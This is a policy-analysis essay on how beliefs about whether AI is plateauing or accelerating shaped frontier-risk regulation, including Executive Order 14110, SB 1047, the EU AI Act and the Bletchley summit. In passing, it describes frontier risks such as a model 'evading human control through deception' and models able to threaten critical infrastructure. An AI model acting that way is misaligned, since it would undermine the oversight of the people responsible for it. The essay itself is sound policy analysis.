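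Said Kaymakci, a career coach and consultant, also concluded that AI had reached a plateau, and wanted more regulation as a result. Kaymakci relied heavily on ChatGPT at work and had believed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was close. In *OpenAI’s ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI* (Bloomberg Government, 2025), published two weeks after GPT-5's launch, Kaymakci argued that a plateau creates its own dangers. Company leaders may have come close to securities fraud if they raised money on the promise of AGI while knowing it was out of reach, and ordinary people's pensions depend on the same share prices. Users were also exposed, because OpenAI had withdrawn models they relied on for work. Kaymakci wanted Congress to require notice before a company retires a model, guaranteed levels of service and clear liability.

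Those measures fit a plateau well, but Kaymakci also asked for a federal AI safety board with the power to pause or recall dangerous systems, which is hard to justify if AI has stopped improving. Kaymakci justified the board by arguing that if the sceptics were wrong and OpenAI really was close to AGI, a company that could not manage a product launch should not be left to manage AGI alone. West (2026), testifying to the Senate Banking Committee for the AI Now Institute, addressed only the economic danger, urging Congress to intervene before a crisis and to prevent a bailout of the industry.

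*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the most developed argument on this side. They accept that technical advances have been rapid and do not claim that AI has stalled. They say their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast. As in the 2024 essay on scaling, they tie AI's economic effects to products and adoption, which they expect to take decades. Electric power did little for factory productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, until owners redesigned their factories. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

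Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI's benefits and harms both come mainly from its use, governments should focus on how it is used. They reject "nonproliferation" policies, such as requiring licences to build powerful models or banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They argue that the knowledge needed to build powerful models is already widespread, and that restrictions would leave everyone dependent on a few companies whose failures would spread to all their customers. They prefer policies that build resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it, such as incident reporting, whistleblower protection, early warning systems and stronger defences for likely targets of attack. They rank discrimination, inequality and job losses in particular occupations well above catastrophe.

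They also deny that regulation necessarily slows adoption. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set clear rules for small drones in 2016, registrations rose quickly. Their essay therefore supports more regulation of some things and less of others, which its title does not make obvious. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss one another's work, predicted that the label would be misinterpreted and noted that the argument does not extend to laws on harms such as deepfakes. An official who knows only the title could easily take it as a reason to do nothing.

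### If AI is speeding up

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, starts from the opposite belief in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In four years, AI models had gone from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, and another year or two at that rate might produce what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Congress can take longer than that to pass a law. Amodei also had current evidence, because Anthropic's own model, Claude Mythos Preview, had shown that frontier models could threaten banks and critical infrastructure.

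Amodei proposes regulating AI much as the FAA regulates aviation. Every AI model above a threshold of computing power would have to pass tests by a qualified outside body in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model's release, but only on those four grounds and with safeguards against political favouritism. Developers would have to protect their models from theft and report serious incidents promptly.

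Amodei previously asked for less regulation. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, the dangers were too unclear, and a law would probably have targeted the wrong ones. Anthropic had the same problem with its voluntary safety policy, where a fixed list of requirements could take up 95% of the effort yet omit the largest risks. So in 2025 the company backed laws that only required developers to disclose their safety procedures and incidents. Amodei's current call for more regulation covers AI models, not everything AI affects. He wants lighter regulation of medicine because AI may produce new drugs faster than agencies can review them.

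Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) considers the same dangers and reaches a different conclusion. They concede that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, since an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to change its habits. But they oppose restricting releases because they think rivals and open-weight developers can match the best models within months. They argue that governments should instead put most of their effort into protecting hospitals, schools and power grids. They would accept some voluntary testing before release, because it gives defenders time to prepare. Their disagreement with Amodei is therefore partly about how quickly dangerous abilities spread, which can be measured.

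Others who think AI is moving fast oppose restraint. They argue that AI will bring military and economic power and that China will not slow down, so any country that holds back its companies gives its rival the advantage. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of corporate power over AI, describes President Trump as presenting regulation as a sure way to "lose" a global arms race. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, accepts that their policy conclusions may be right, but for the opposite reason. It argues that because AI is not normal, the West should not slow its defences while its adversaries improve their weapons.

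Some Democrats also worry about the race. *AI's Economic Reckoning*, on Representative Ted Lieu's website, contrasts growing support in the party for a freeze on data-centre construction with Representative Josh Gottheimer's insistence that the country keep building the infrastructure "that allows us to lead". Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, also argued for speed in September 2026. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026), an item drawn from the Guardian, quotes his advice to "run as fast as you can".

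Believing that the US is in an AI race with China does not determine a person's view on regulation either. Amodei firmly believes in the race. The essay compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines, and calls for tighter controls on chip exports to China. Amodei still wants compulsory testing. Whether testing threatens the American lead depends on how long it takes. A few weeks would use up little of a lead measured in months, but a licence that took a year could use up all of it.

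| | Less regulation | More regulation |
|---|---|---|
| **Perceived plateau** | City Journal: frontier danger is speculative, while compliance costs are real | Kaymakci in Bloomberg Government: inflated claims endanger investors and users. Narayanan and Kapoor: govern use and build resilience (they expect slow effects, not stalled models) |
| **Perceived acceleration** | Huang, in Slashdot's item, and *AI Is Not Normal Technology*: slowing down would give rivals the advantage | Amodei: test the strongest models and let the government block unsafe ones |

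Most of these people did not derive their policies from beliefs about AI's pace. Another City Journal article cited economic growth, not a slowdown, in opposing limits on AI proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. In January 2025 the Trump administration treated regulation as a handicap in a race, and in August Sacks treated it as unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor recommended resilience both before and after Mythos Preview. Amodei believed in rapid progress throughout, but first asked for disclosure and later for binding tests.

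Kaymakci, the exception, once feared that overregulation would help China but changed sides because of GPT-5. People who publish essays on AI policy are also more committed to their views than most. A legislator with no settled view is much more likely to be influenced by the latest impression of the technology.

### Does each story serve its teller?

Each argument in the table serves somebody's interests, and critics have often dismissed the arguments for that reason. The AI Now Institute charges the whole industry with self-interest. Throughout 2023, companies insisted that they cared about safety and favoured regulation. Sam Altman told Congress that regulation was "essential", but fifteen months later OpenAI was lobbying against California's SB 1047, which would have imposed basic documentation and review requirements on developers of the most advanced models. AI Now attributes the reversal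 to a shift of political power towards deregulation.

The dates don't fit that explanation well. OpenAI opposed the bill in August 2024, before Trump's election victory and before the first reports that scaling was in trouble, so neither a change of government nor a perceived plateau can explain its opposition. It seems more likely that the company found it easy to support regulation in general and objected once a particular bill would have bound it, as AI Now also suggests. But not every opponent was protecting a business. Narayanan and Kapoor say that many scholars who opposed SB 1047 thought the government was restricting people's freedom on premises it had not justified.

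Anthropic's conduct is harder to interpret. In its letters on SB 1047, it first opposed the bill and later told the governor that the benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain. AI Now calls this dragging its feet. Amodei cites the same letters as evidence of an honest struggle with the problem of rigid rules, but they are consistent with either account.

In September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace of development, critics looked for a financial motive. Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggested in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in the left-leaning American Prospect, that the two companies' high spending could be the real reason. They also called the industry's plans for joint self-regulation "cartelization". A day later, Dayen (2026) argued more directly in *Will an AI Slowdown Tank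 the Economy?* that slowing down was in the labs' financial interest, while their suppliers and Wall Street needed them to keep spending. He said Huang had a financial interest too, since his company would suffer most from a slowdown. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, also doubted that a race costing billions made a good sales pitch.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replied to the wider suspicion that such warnings are marketing, a distraction or a way to shut out competitors. Alexander cited a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which more than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power at 10% or more. Alexander added that several company leaders had given the same warnings before they had companies. This is strong evidence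 that the fear is sincere and widely shared, but it only partly answers the American Prospect, because someone who has sincerely feared AI for twenty years can still time a call for a slowdown to save the most money.

The financial explanation also has problems. Hornstein, in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*, reported that the pledges had unsettled some of the labs' customers and that their effect on the companies' planned share offerings was unclear. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic had just had two consecutive profitable quarters, so high spending explains its position less well than it might explain OpenAI's. Karpf pointed to another interest, which was that Anthropic was winning the race and a company in the lead has less to lose if the race slows. Karpf still granted that Amodei's concern might be genuine, and objected mainly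 to letting the industry regulate itself.

Karpf's approach seems the most useful. A motive can explain why someone makes an argument at a particular time, but it is weak evidence of whether the argument is correct. Motives are a good reason to want independent tests of the danger and to keep people who profit from a rule from administering it.

### How a story about pace becomes a rule

In *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, a 2026 article in a Washington University law journal, Boine mainly argues that stories make some policies seem natural and others naive, and that policymakers depend on stories most when a technology is new and poorly understood. Boine also rejects the view that talk of AGI is merely hype, because OpenAI was founded to build AGI and most of its first employees believed in that goal.

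Boine's first case is the race with China. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a game of great cultural importance in China. In May 2017 it beat the Chinese player Ke Jie, and two months later China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called the matches China's "Sputnik moment". American writers and officials took up the comparison, which made export controls seem obvious and cooperation on safety seem dangerous. Boine notes that the Chinese plan did not mention the United States, and thinks the American response probably encouraged the race it assumed was already under way. The timing suggests that the matches prompted China's plan, but many countries published AI strategies around then, and Canada's came before China's.

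The second case, the European Union's AI Act, left clearer evidence. Its first draft responded to scandals over biased algorithms in hiring, policing and welfare. ChatGPT was released during the drafting, and negotiators needed rules for general-purpose models with hardly any record of harm to guide them. AI safety researchers had followed the leading companies for years and could offer a theory that scaling made models predictably more capable, so the computation used in training could serve as a proxy for risk. The final law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

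Boine notes that companion chatbots may fall outside both parts of the law. They need far less computation than the threshold, and they are not on the list of high-risk uses, although a 14-year-old took his own life after a chatbot encouraged him to. Boine chose two cases in which stories clearly mattered, and cannot show what the law would have said without them. Still, negotiators turned a belief about how AI progresses into a legal test when they adopted the threshold, which they took from people who already had one prepared.

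In Kingdon's terms, the perceived pace of AI changes which arguments officials find credible, and policy entrepreneurs decide which proposals to attach to those arguments. Attention to frontier risk can therefore follow perceived pace even if a plateau sometimes leads to stricter rules and an acceleration to looser ones. Predicting which proposal an official will adopt requires knowing who has a draft ready, who will pay to promote it and how many institutions must cooperate.

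Amodei's side was well prepared in June 2026. Anthropic published a legislative proposal alongside the essay and promised substantial money to support it. Amodei described policymakers' unusual openness as a "window of opportunity". Resilience needs new legislation, funding and coordination among many agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the federal government is not known for doing these things well. A testing requirement for a handful of companies is much easier to enact, even if officials find both arguments equally convincing.

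## What did the sense of rapid progress put on the agenda in 2022 and 2023?

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, government AI policies dealt mostly with uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. By the end of 2023, the US president had ordered companies to report on their largest models, 28 countries and the European Union (EU) had signed a declaration on frontier risk, and EU negotiators had agreed on legal duties for developers of general-purpose models.

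### From a chatbot to talk of extinction

ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, according to Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*. GPT-4 followed on 14 March, and the two releases persuaded many people that AI was advancing very fast.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) eight days after GPT-4's release. Its signatories asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They also wanted regulators dedicated to AI, strict certification, and liability rules for harm caused by AI. The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May. No leading lab paused, but the British MP Damian Collins cited the letter in a debate on a data protection bill when he argued that companies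 should have to show their systems are safe.

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman testified to a US Senate judiciary subcommittee. He called regulation essential and proposed a new agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke licences. Eight days later the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their joint statement, quoted in Dazed, listed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats".

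On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The same three company heads signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had just left Google to speak freely. In September, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen quoted the statement, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Generative AI Poses Challenges for Europe* (2023). Officials that spring had little to go on except two impressive products and the alarm of people who built such systems.

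In July 2023 the White House got its first agreement, in which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to test their models internally and externally before releasing them. Critics called it too vague and pointed out that the EU and China were doing more. Members of Congress had introduced more than 20 AI bills within a few months, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Washington rushing to put guardrails on AI* (2023). At a packed hearing that month, Anthropic's Dario Amodei told senators, "We don't have a lot of time," and the Democratic chair, Richard Blumenthal, remarked on the rare "bipartisan unanimity".

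The pace of progress was only one of the senators' reasons for wanting to regulate AI. Blumenthal said Congress must not repeat the delay that had let social media do so much damage. Regret over an earlier failure is the kind of feedback that Kingdon places in the problem stream, and it would have weighed on senators even if GPT-4 had been a disappointment. Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, had sponsored a bill to deny AI companies the legal immunity that social media platforms enjoy. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, called China's new approach to regulating AI a "wake-up call". Hawley also asked whether Congress would do anything, and it passed no major AI law that year.

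### Britain changes course

Britain allows a fairly clean comparison because Sunak, who took office a few weeks before ChatGPT appeared, was prime minister both before and after the change. His government's March 2023 white paper on AI regulation left existing regulators to govern uses of the technology. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), the white paper acknowledged the importance of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, but called specific rules for them "premature". The government also announced £100 million for a taskforce meant mainly to give Britain its own AI capability and encourage firms to adopt the technology.

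Less than three months later, Sunak announced the first international AI Safety Summit. The government refocused the taskforce on safety and chose Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur who had signed the pause letter, to lead it. By the summit it had become the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Ritchie and colleagues describe it as the first government body of its kind.

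The summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. China attended despite objections from some Conservatives and signed the Bletchley Declaration, which singled out risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. Governments and developers agreed to cooperate on testing models, and participants commissioned a regular scientific report on frontier risk. *Ethics and Responsible AI Deployment* (2023) notes that the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced a separate American institute there. In a London speech, Vice President Kamala Harris urged governments to regulate existing models as well as future ones.

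In 2018 a House of Lords committee suggested that Britain host a summit on the ethical use of AI by the end of 2019. The committee thought that AI's real risks were "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines. The company heads whom Sunak met in May 2023 revived the idea of an international summit under British leadership, but by then its subject had become the danger from superintelligent machines.

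Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, finds that Britain shifted its approach to AI in response to a perceived crisis and to the framing of AI as a threat to humanity. The study uses a form of policy analysis that treats ideas, as well as interests, as causes of policy. Cheung also suggests that the ability to set the agenda on digital matters is becoming a distinct kind of power.

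The timing supports the finding, but the size of the shift depends on the measure. Britain gained an institute, a summit and a new vocabulary, but its legal position hardly changed. Shortly before Bletchley, Sunak said that AI companies should not be left "marking their own homework". He then said that Britain would not "rush to regulate", and asked how a government could write sensible laws for something it did not fully understand. Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, attacked him for warning the public about threats to their way of life while declining to act on them. A perceived crisis also does not explain everything Sunak did, since he had wanted a leading role for Britain in technology after Brexit well before anyone in his government talked about extinction.

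### What Executive Order 14110 contained

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit opened. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden wrote that the "rapid speed at which AI capabilities are advancing" compelled the United States to lead. He was citing pace itself as grounds for acting, which is about as plain a statement as the theory would predict.

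The frontier-risk measures centred on a new term, "dual-use foundation model", meaning a large, general model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Biden's definition gave three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception. Artificial general intelligence had barely appeared in the federal documents that Schiff studied, which ran to 2020, but three years later a legal definition included loss of control.

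Any company training such a model had to tell the government its plans, who held the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), and how it protected them from theft. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harm. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote standards for these tests, companies had to include any results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication.

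These duties applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Ritchie and colleagues note that the general threshold was higher than any system had reached at the time, so at first companies mostly had to report their plans. They did not need a licence, and the government gained no power to stop a release.

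The measures on present harm took up more of the order and involved many more agencies. The table sorts the main provisions and lists the earlier policy or legal power each drew on.

| Subject | What the order required | Kind of risk | What it drew on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest models | Developers report training plans, security and test results | Frontier | The Defense Production Act of 1950. The duty itself was new |
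| Foreign customers of US cloud firms | The Commerce Department proposes rules making cloud firms report foreigners who train large models | Frontier | A January 2021 order on checking foreign customers' identity |
| Biological weapons | Researchers with federal life-science funding buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders | Frontier | Existing guidance on screening |
| Models with public weights | The Commerce Department consults the public and recommends a policy | Frontier | No earlier measure named |
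| Fake images, audio and text | The Commerce Department reports on labelling and detection, then writes guidance | Present | Existing technical standards |
| Work | Officials report on lost jobs and write good practice for employers | Present | Existing labour law and training programmes |
| Discrimination | Agencies issue guidance on hiring, tenant screening and benefits, and report on AI in criminal justice | Present | Civil rights law and the 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights |
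| Patients | The health department sets up a programme to record clinical errors involving AI | Present | Existing patient safety organisations |
| The government's own AI | Agencies adopt minimum safeguards wherever AI affects people's rights or safety | Present | The Blueprint and NIST's risk framework |

A few provisions addressed risks from both current and future AI. Agencies had to assess how AI might make power, water and other critical systems easier to attack. NIST's testing guidelines were mainly for dual-use models, but the agency's framework covers ordinary ones.

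Most of the executive order's provisions on present harms told agencies to write reports or guidance, and Biden could only "encourage" independent regulators to use their powers. But the reporting rule placed a direct duty on private companies. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) judges that the order's most expansive new steps concerned national security risks from frontier models. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, classes the order as a whole as applying mainly to the government. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) calls it "soft law" that largely traded enforceable rules for voluntary commitments. These judgements are compatible because the one strong duty applied to only a handful of firms.

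Most of the measures against present harms had a longer history. The White House published its Blueprint in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, and NIST finished its framework in January 2023, after work that Congress had ordered two years earlier. By late 2023 Washington therefore had some of the instruments that Schiff had found largely missing in 2020, and Biden's staff could copy them into the order. They had to write the reporting rule for large models almost from scratch, though the idea had been circulating since the summer. By then researchers had proposed "frontier AI regulation", which would apply only to the few models that need enormous computing power and would leave most companies alone. Critics objected that it would centralise power and rested on speculative dangers.

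### The EU AI Act as a test

The EU was already working on an AI bill when ChatGPT was released. Comparing drafts from before and after the release makes it possible to distinguish the issues that the sense of rapid progress added from those already under discussion that it sped up.

The AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, was designed to regulate AI according to its use. It would have banned a few uses, such as social scoring, placed strict duties on high-risk ones, such as screening job applicants, and left others, such as spam filtering, alone. A model that could do thousands of tasks did not fit any of these categories. The Future of Life Institute, along with others, made this point in a public consultation that August, nineteen months before it published the pause letter.

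Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, traces how EU member states took up general-purpose AI in their work on the Act. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of member states, suggested treating general-purpose AI separately. France took up the question in 2022. On 6 December 2022 the Council adopted a text that placed certain obligations on providers of general-purpose systems. ChatGPT had been released only six days earlier, so it can have had no real influence on the text. But the obligations were weak. They applied only to systems that might be put to a high-risk use, and the text left the details to a later measure.

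Parliament's June 2023 position went much further, giving developers of foundation models duties of their own, however the models were later used. Gstrein and colleagues cite an adviser in the Parliament who said the aim was to cover the whole chain from developer to user, with developers identifying risks and doing more testing and documentation. France, Germany, Italy and Spain challenged Parliament's approach in the autumn negotiations. General-purpose AI was one of the most disputed subjects, and the parties settled it on 8 December after a 36-hour session.

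The final deal has two tiers. Every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, have a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of free, open-source models need to do only the last two. Providers of models above the systemic-risk threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations must also evaluate them, test them adversarially, report serious incidents and secure them against attack. That threshold was a tenth of the American one, and only a handful of models exceeded it at the time.

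Uuk argues that ChatGPT "did not reveal this problem for the first time", but made it politically impossible to ignore. Uuk worked on these provisions at the Future of Life Institute and so has a stake in this account, but the order of the drafts supports it. Gstrein and colleagues write that ChatGPT surprised EU legislators. Both accounts can be right, because legislators could have known about the gap without expecting 100 million people to start using a product that fell into it.

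Uuk's argument holds better for the lower tier, which came out of the debates of 2021 and 2022, than for the upper one. The Council's text had nothing like the systemic-risk category or its computing threshold. Negotiators added both in 2023, once they could see that a few very large models might dominate the market. The mood of 2023 contributed something new here, although safety researchers had already worked out why computing power might serve as a proxy for risk.

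In Kingdon's terms, the Future of Life Institute was a textbook policy entrepreneur, because it had identified the gap and had views on how to fill it before most politicians had heard of the problem. But the letter that made it famous instead asked for a pause, which it did not get.

### Who gained from the window

Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025), in *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing*, apply the multiple streams framework to large technology companies. They treat ChatGPT's launch as a focusing event and conclude that generative AI sped up the concentration of power in those companies. The paper is theoretical and explains how the firms could gain influence at each stage of policymaking, but it does not measure how much they gained.

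In the problem stream, the companies employ many of the best researchers, fund university work and own platforms on which the news media depend, so they can affect which dangers seem real. DataEthics' *Big Tech Is Still Pulling the Strings in Politics* highlights conflicts of interest from the article, including Google's firing of Timnit Gebru, a researcher who had publicly raised concerns about the new kinds of model. In the policy stream, the firms own the infrastructure, so their solutions look cheap and feasible. In the politics stream, they lobby, finance political actors and hire former officials. In a poster, Khanal and colleagues argue that companies active in all three streams compromise the streams' independence. They also add a fourth stream for technology itself, which the companies control.

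In 2023, seven companies appeared at the White House to announce the promises the government would judge them by. The same year, three chief executives discussed existential risk with Sunak and suggested that Britain lead a summit, which it then did.

The difficulty is deciding which companies count as Big Tech. Khanal and colleagues define it as large companies that control digital platforms with self-reinforcing advantages of scale. That describes Google but not OpenAI or Anthropic, whose leaders were the most prominent company voices on frontier risk, though Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and Amazon put $4 billion into Anthropic in September 2023. The companies also faced new requirements despite their influence over the agenda, since the EU imposed duties on them and Biden required reports.

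In a 2026 sequel, the same researchers call the largest firms "super policy entrepreneurs" because these firms work in every stream and at every stage of policymaking. The researchers had expected more clashes between the firms and governments, according to the National University of Singapore article *Big Tech doesn't just build the tools, it shapes the rules*. They found something closer to what Taeihagh, one of the three researchers, calls "symbiosis".

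### Attention followed belief, and new measures needed an old vehicle

The evidence fits the first prediction, that attention to frontier risk follows perceived pace, so far as this period can test it. Sunak's government thought rules for foundation models premature in March and was organising a world summit on their dangers by June. Biden cited speed as a reason for acting. The timing also suggests that attention followed perceived progress rather than progress itself, because the technique behind ChatGPT had existed for most of 2022 without attracting much notice in government, and officials responded only once the public had used it.

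However, the evidence covers only a period when the sense of rapid progress was rising, and other influences grew at the same time. Senators regretted their inaction on social media, the American and British governments both wanted to lead, and companies had begun to ask for regulation. Any of these could have brought frontier risk onto the agenda somewhat later without GPT-4. Frontier risk had also come up before. Boris Johnson warned the United Nations in 2019 about "pink-eyed terminators", and Britain's 2021 AI strategy promised future work on catastrophic dangers. Neither led to much, which roughly fits the prediction for years when few people thought AI was moving quickly.

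The third prediction, that a window favours proposals prepared beforehand, has a more mixed record. It holds for most of the order's present-harm measures, for the checks on foreign cloud customers and for the EU's lower tier. It also helps explain why the pause and Altman's licensing agency failed, since neither came with a draft that legislators could adopt. But governments designed and adopted the safety institutes, the American reporting rule and the EU's systemic-risk tier, all important measures, within about a year of ChatGPT's release. The prediction as first stated did not allow for so many new measures.

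These three measures all built on something already in place. The British institute took over a taskforce that already had money and staff, Biden's lawyers used a statute from the Korean War, and EU negotiators added a tier to a bill that was already two years old. Congress had nothing similar to build on, and a year of bipartisan alarm there produced hearings and draft bills. It seems that officials can produce a new proposal quickly during a surge of concern if they can attach it to a power, a budget or a bill they already have.

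Measures adopted this way are also easy to undo. The companies' promises of July 2023 carried no penalties, and the Bletchley Declaration was not binding. Neither the British nor the American institute had a statutory basis, so a minister or commerce secretary could change its purpose. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 (CounselStack, *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*).

The EU's rules for general-purpose models are the exception, because repealing them would take another vote in both Parliament and the Council. They were also by far the slowest to take effect. Companies' duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission was due to gain the power to enforce them, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, in August 2026, more than two and a half years after the deal.

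## What happened to frontier-risk policy when AI seemed to stall, 2024 to 2025?

The American measures of 2023 depended mainly on an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. About ten weeks earlier, news reports had persuaded many people that AI was stalling, so the two events may seem connected. The belief in a plateau spread twice, in November 2024 and again in August 2025 after the release of GPT-5. The table shows the main policy decisions alongside these two periods.

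| Date | Decision or event | Common view of AI's pace |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 | Fast |
| 5 November 2024 | Donald Trump wins the presidential election | Fast |
| From 9 November 2024 | Reports of trouble with larger models | First perceived plateau |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110, and DeepSeek releases R1 | Fast again, with China close behind |
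| 23 January 2025 | Trump signs a replacement order | Fast |
| 11 February 2025 | Vice President JD Vance speaks at the Paris summit | Fast |
| 14 February 2025 | Britain renames its AI Safety Institute | Fast |
| 3 June 2025 | The United States renames its institute | Fast |
| 1 July 2025 | The Senate rejects a moratorium on state AI laws | Fast |
| Mid-July 2025 | Washington agrees to resume sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China | Fast |
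| 23 July 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan | Fast |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 | Second perceived plateau |
| 29 September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | Plateau talk still common |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs an order against state AI laws | Mixed |
| Later in December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act | Mixed |

The third column is simplified, since some people believed in a plateau throughout and others never did. But the order of events is clear enough to rule out several explanations.

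### A veto that cited rapid progress

SB 1047, by the California state senator Scott Wiener, was the most ambitious state bill on frontier risk up to that time. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train. It aimed to prevent "critical harms" such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and would have made developers liable in some cases (Gluck, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, 2024). Developers would have needed a way to switch off the models they controlled (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024).

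The legislature passed the bill in August 2024. AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* repeated Wiener's remark to reporters that lawmakers should for once act before the harm occurs. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) listed Google, Meta and OpenAI as opponents, and Anthropic and Elon Musk as cautious supporters.

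Governor Gavin Newsom wrote in the official veto message (Newsom, 2024) that AI capabilities "continue to scale at an impressive pace", and none of the reasons given for the veto involved a slowdown. Newsom objected that a rule aimed only at the largest models would give the public false confidence about a fast-moving technology, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data, so a large model doing something trivial would have faced strict standards.

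Newsom accepted that there was a problem to solve and that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. He said a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did nothing. He wanted a rule based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. In the message, he also mentioned that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks in the previous 30 days.

The AI newsletter thezvi argued that Newsom could not really have thought the bill too narrow, and had either given in to heavy lobbying or done what seemed best for a future presidential campaign. His later support for a different bill makes his stated objections look somewhat more sincere. On either reading, a belief that AI had stalled played no part in the veto. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model less than three weeks before the veto, and the reports about scaling came six weeks after it.

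### A promise from 2023

Trump had promised to repeal Biden's order long before anyone reported trouble with larger models. According to Fortune (2024), he began making the pledge on the campaign trail soon after Biden signed the order in October 2023, and the Republican platform of July 2024 included it. The first report of trouble with larger models appeared four days after the election.

Within hours of taking office, Trump issued 46 executive actions. AEI (2025), a newsletter from the American Enterprise Institute, called the repeal of Biden's order the most consequential of them for AI. Three days later, the replacement order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), made "global AI dominance" the aim of federal policy and gave Trump's advisers 180 days to write an action plan. The advisers also had to identify all agency actions taken under Biden's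 order, and agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new aim. In the accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), the White House presented this as a kept promise and complained of burdens on companies and "engineered social agendas" in AI systems. Neither document contains a claim that AI was progressing slowly or that its dangers were distant.

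Biden's officials tightened export controls on AI even after the November reports. In the week before leaving office, they issued a rule that limited exports of advanced chips to most of the world and, for the first time, exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before it took effect.

### DeepSeek as a policy event

DeepSeek released R1 on the day of Trump's inauguration, and technology shares fell a week later. Trump called the model's rise a "wake-up call" for American industry, and Meyer (2025), writing in Fortune, thought the administration had been as surprised as investors. Thierer (2025), a policy analyst, called R1 an "AI Sputnik moment" in testimony to the House science committee.

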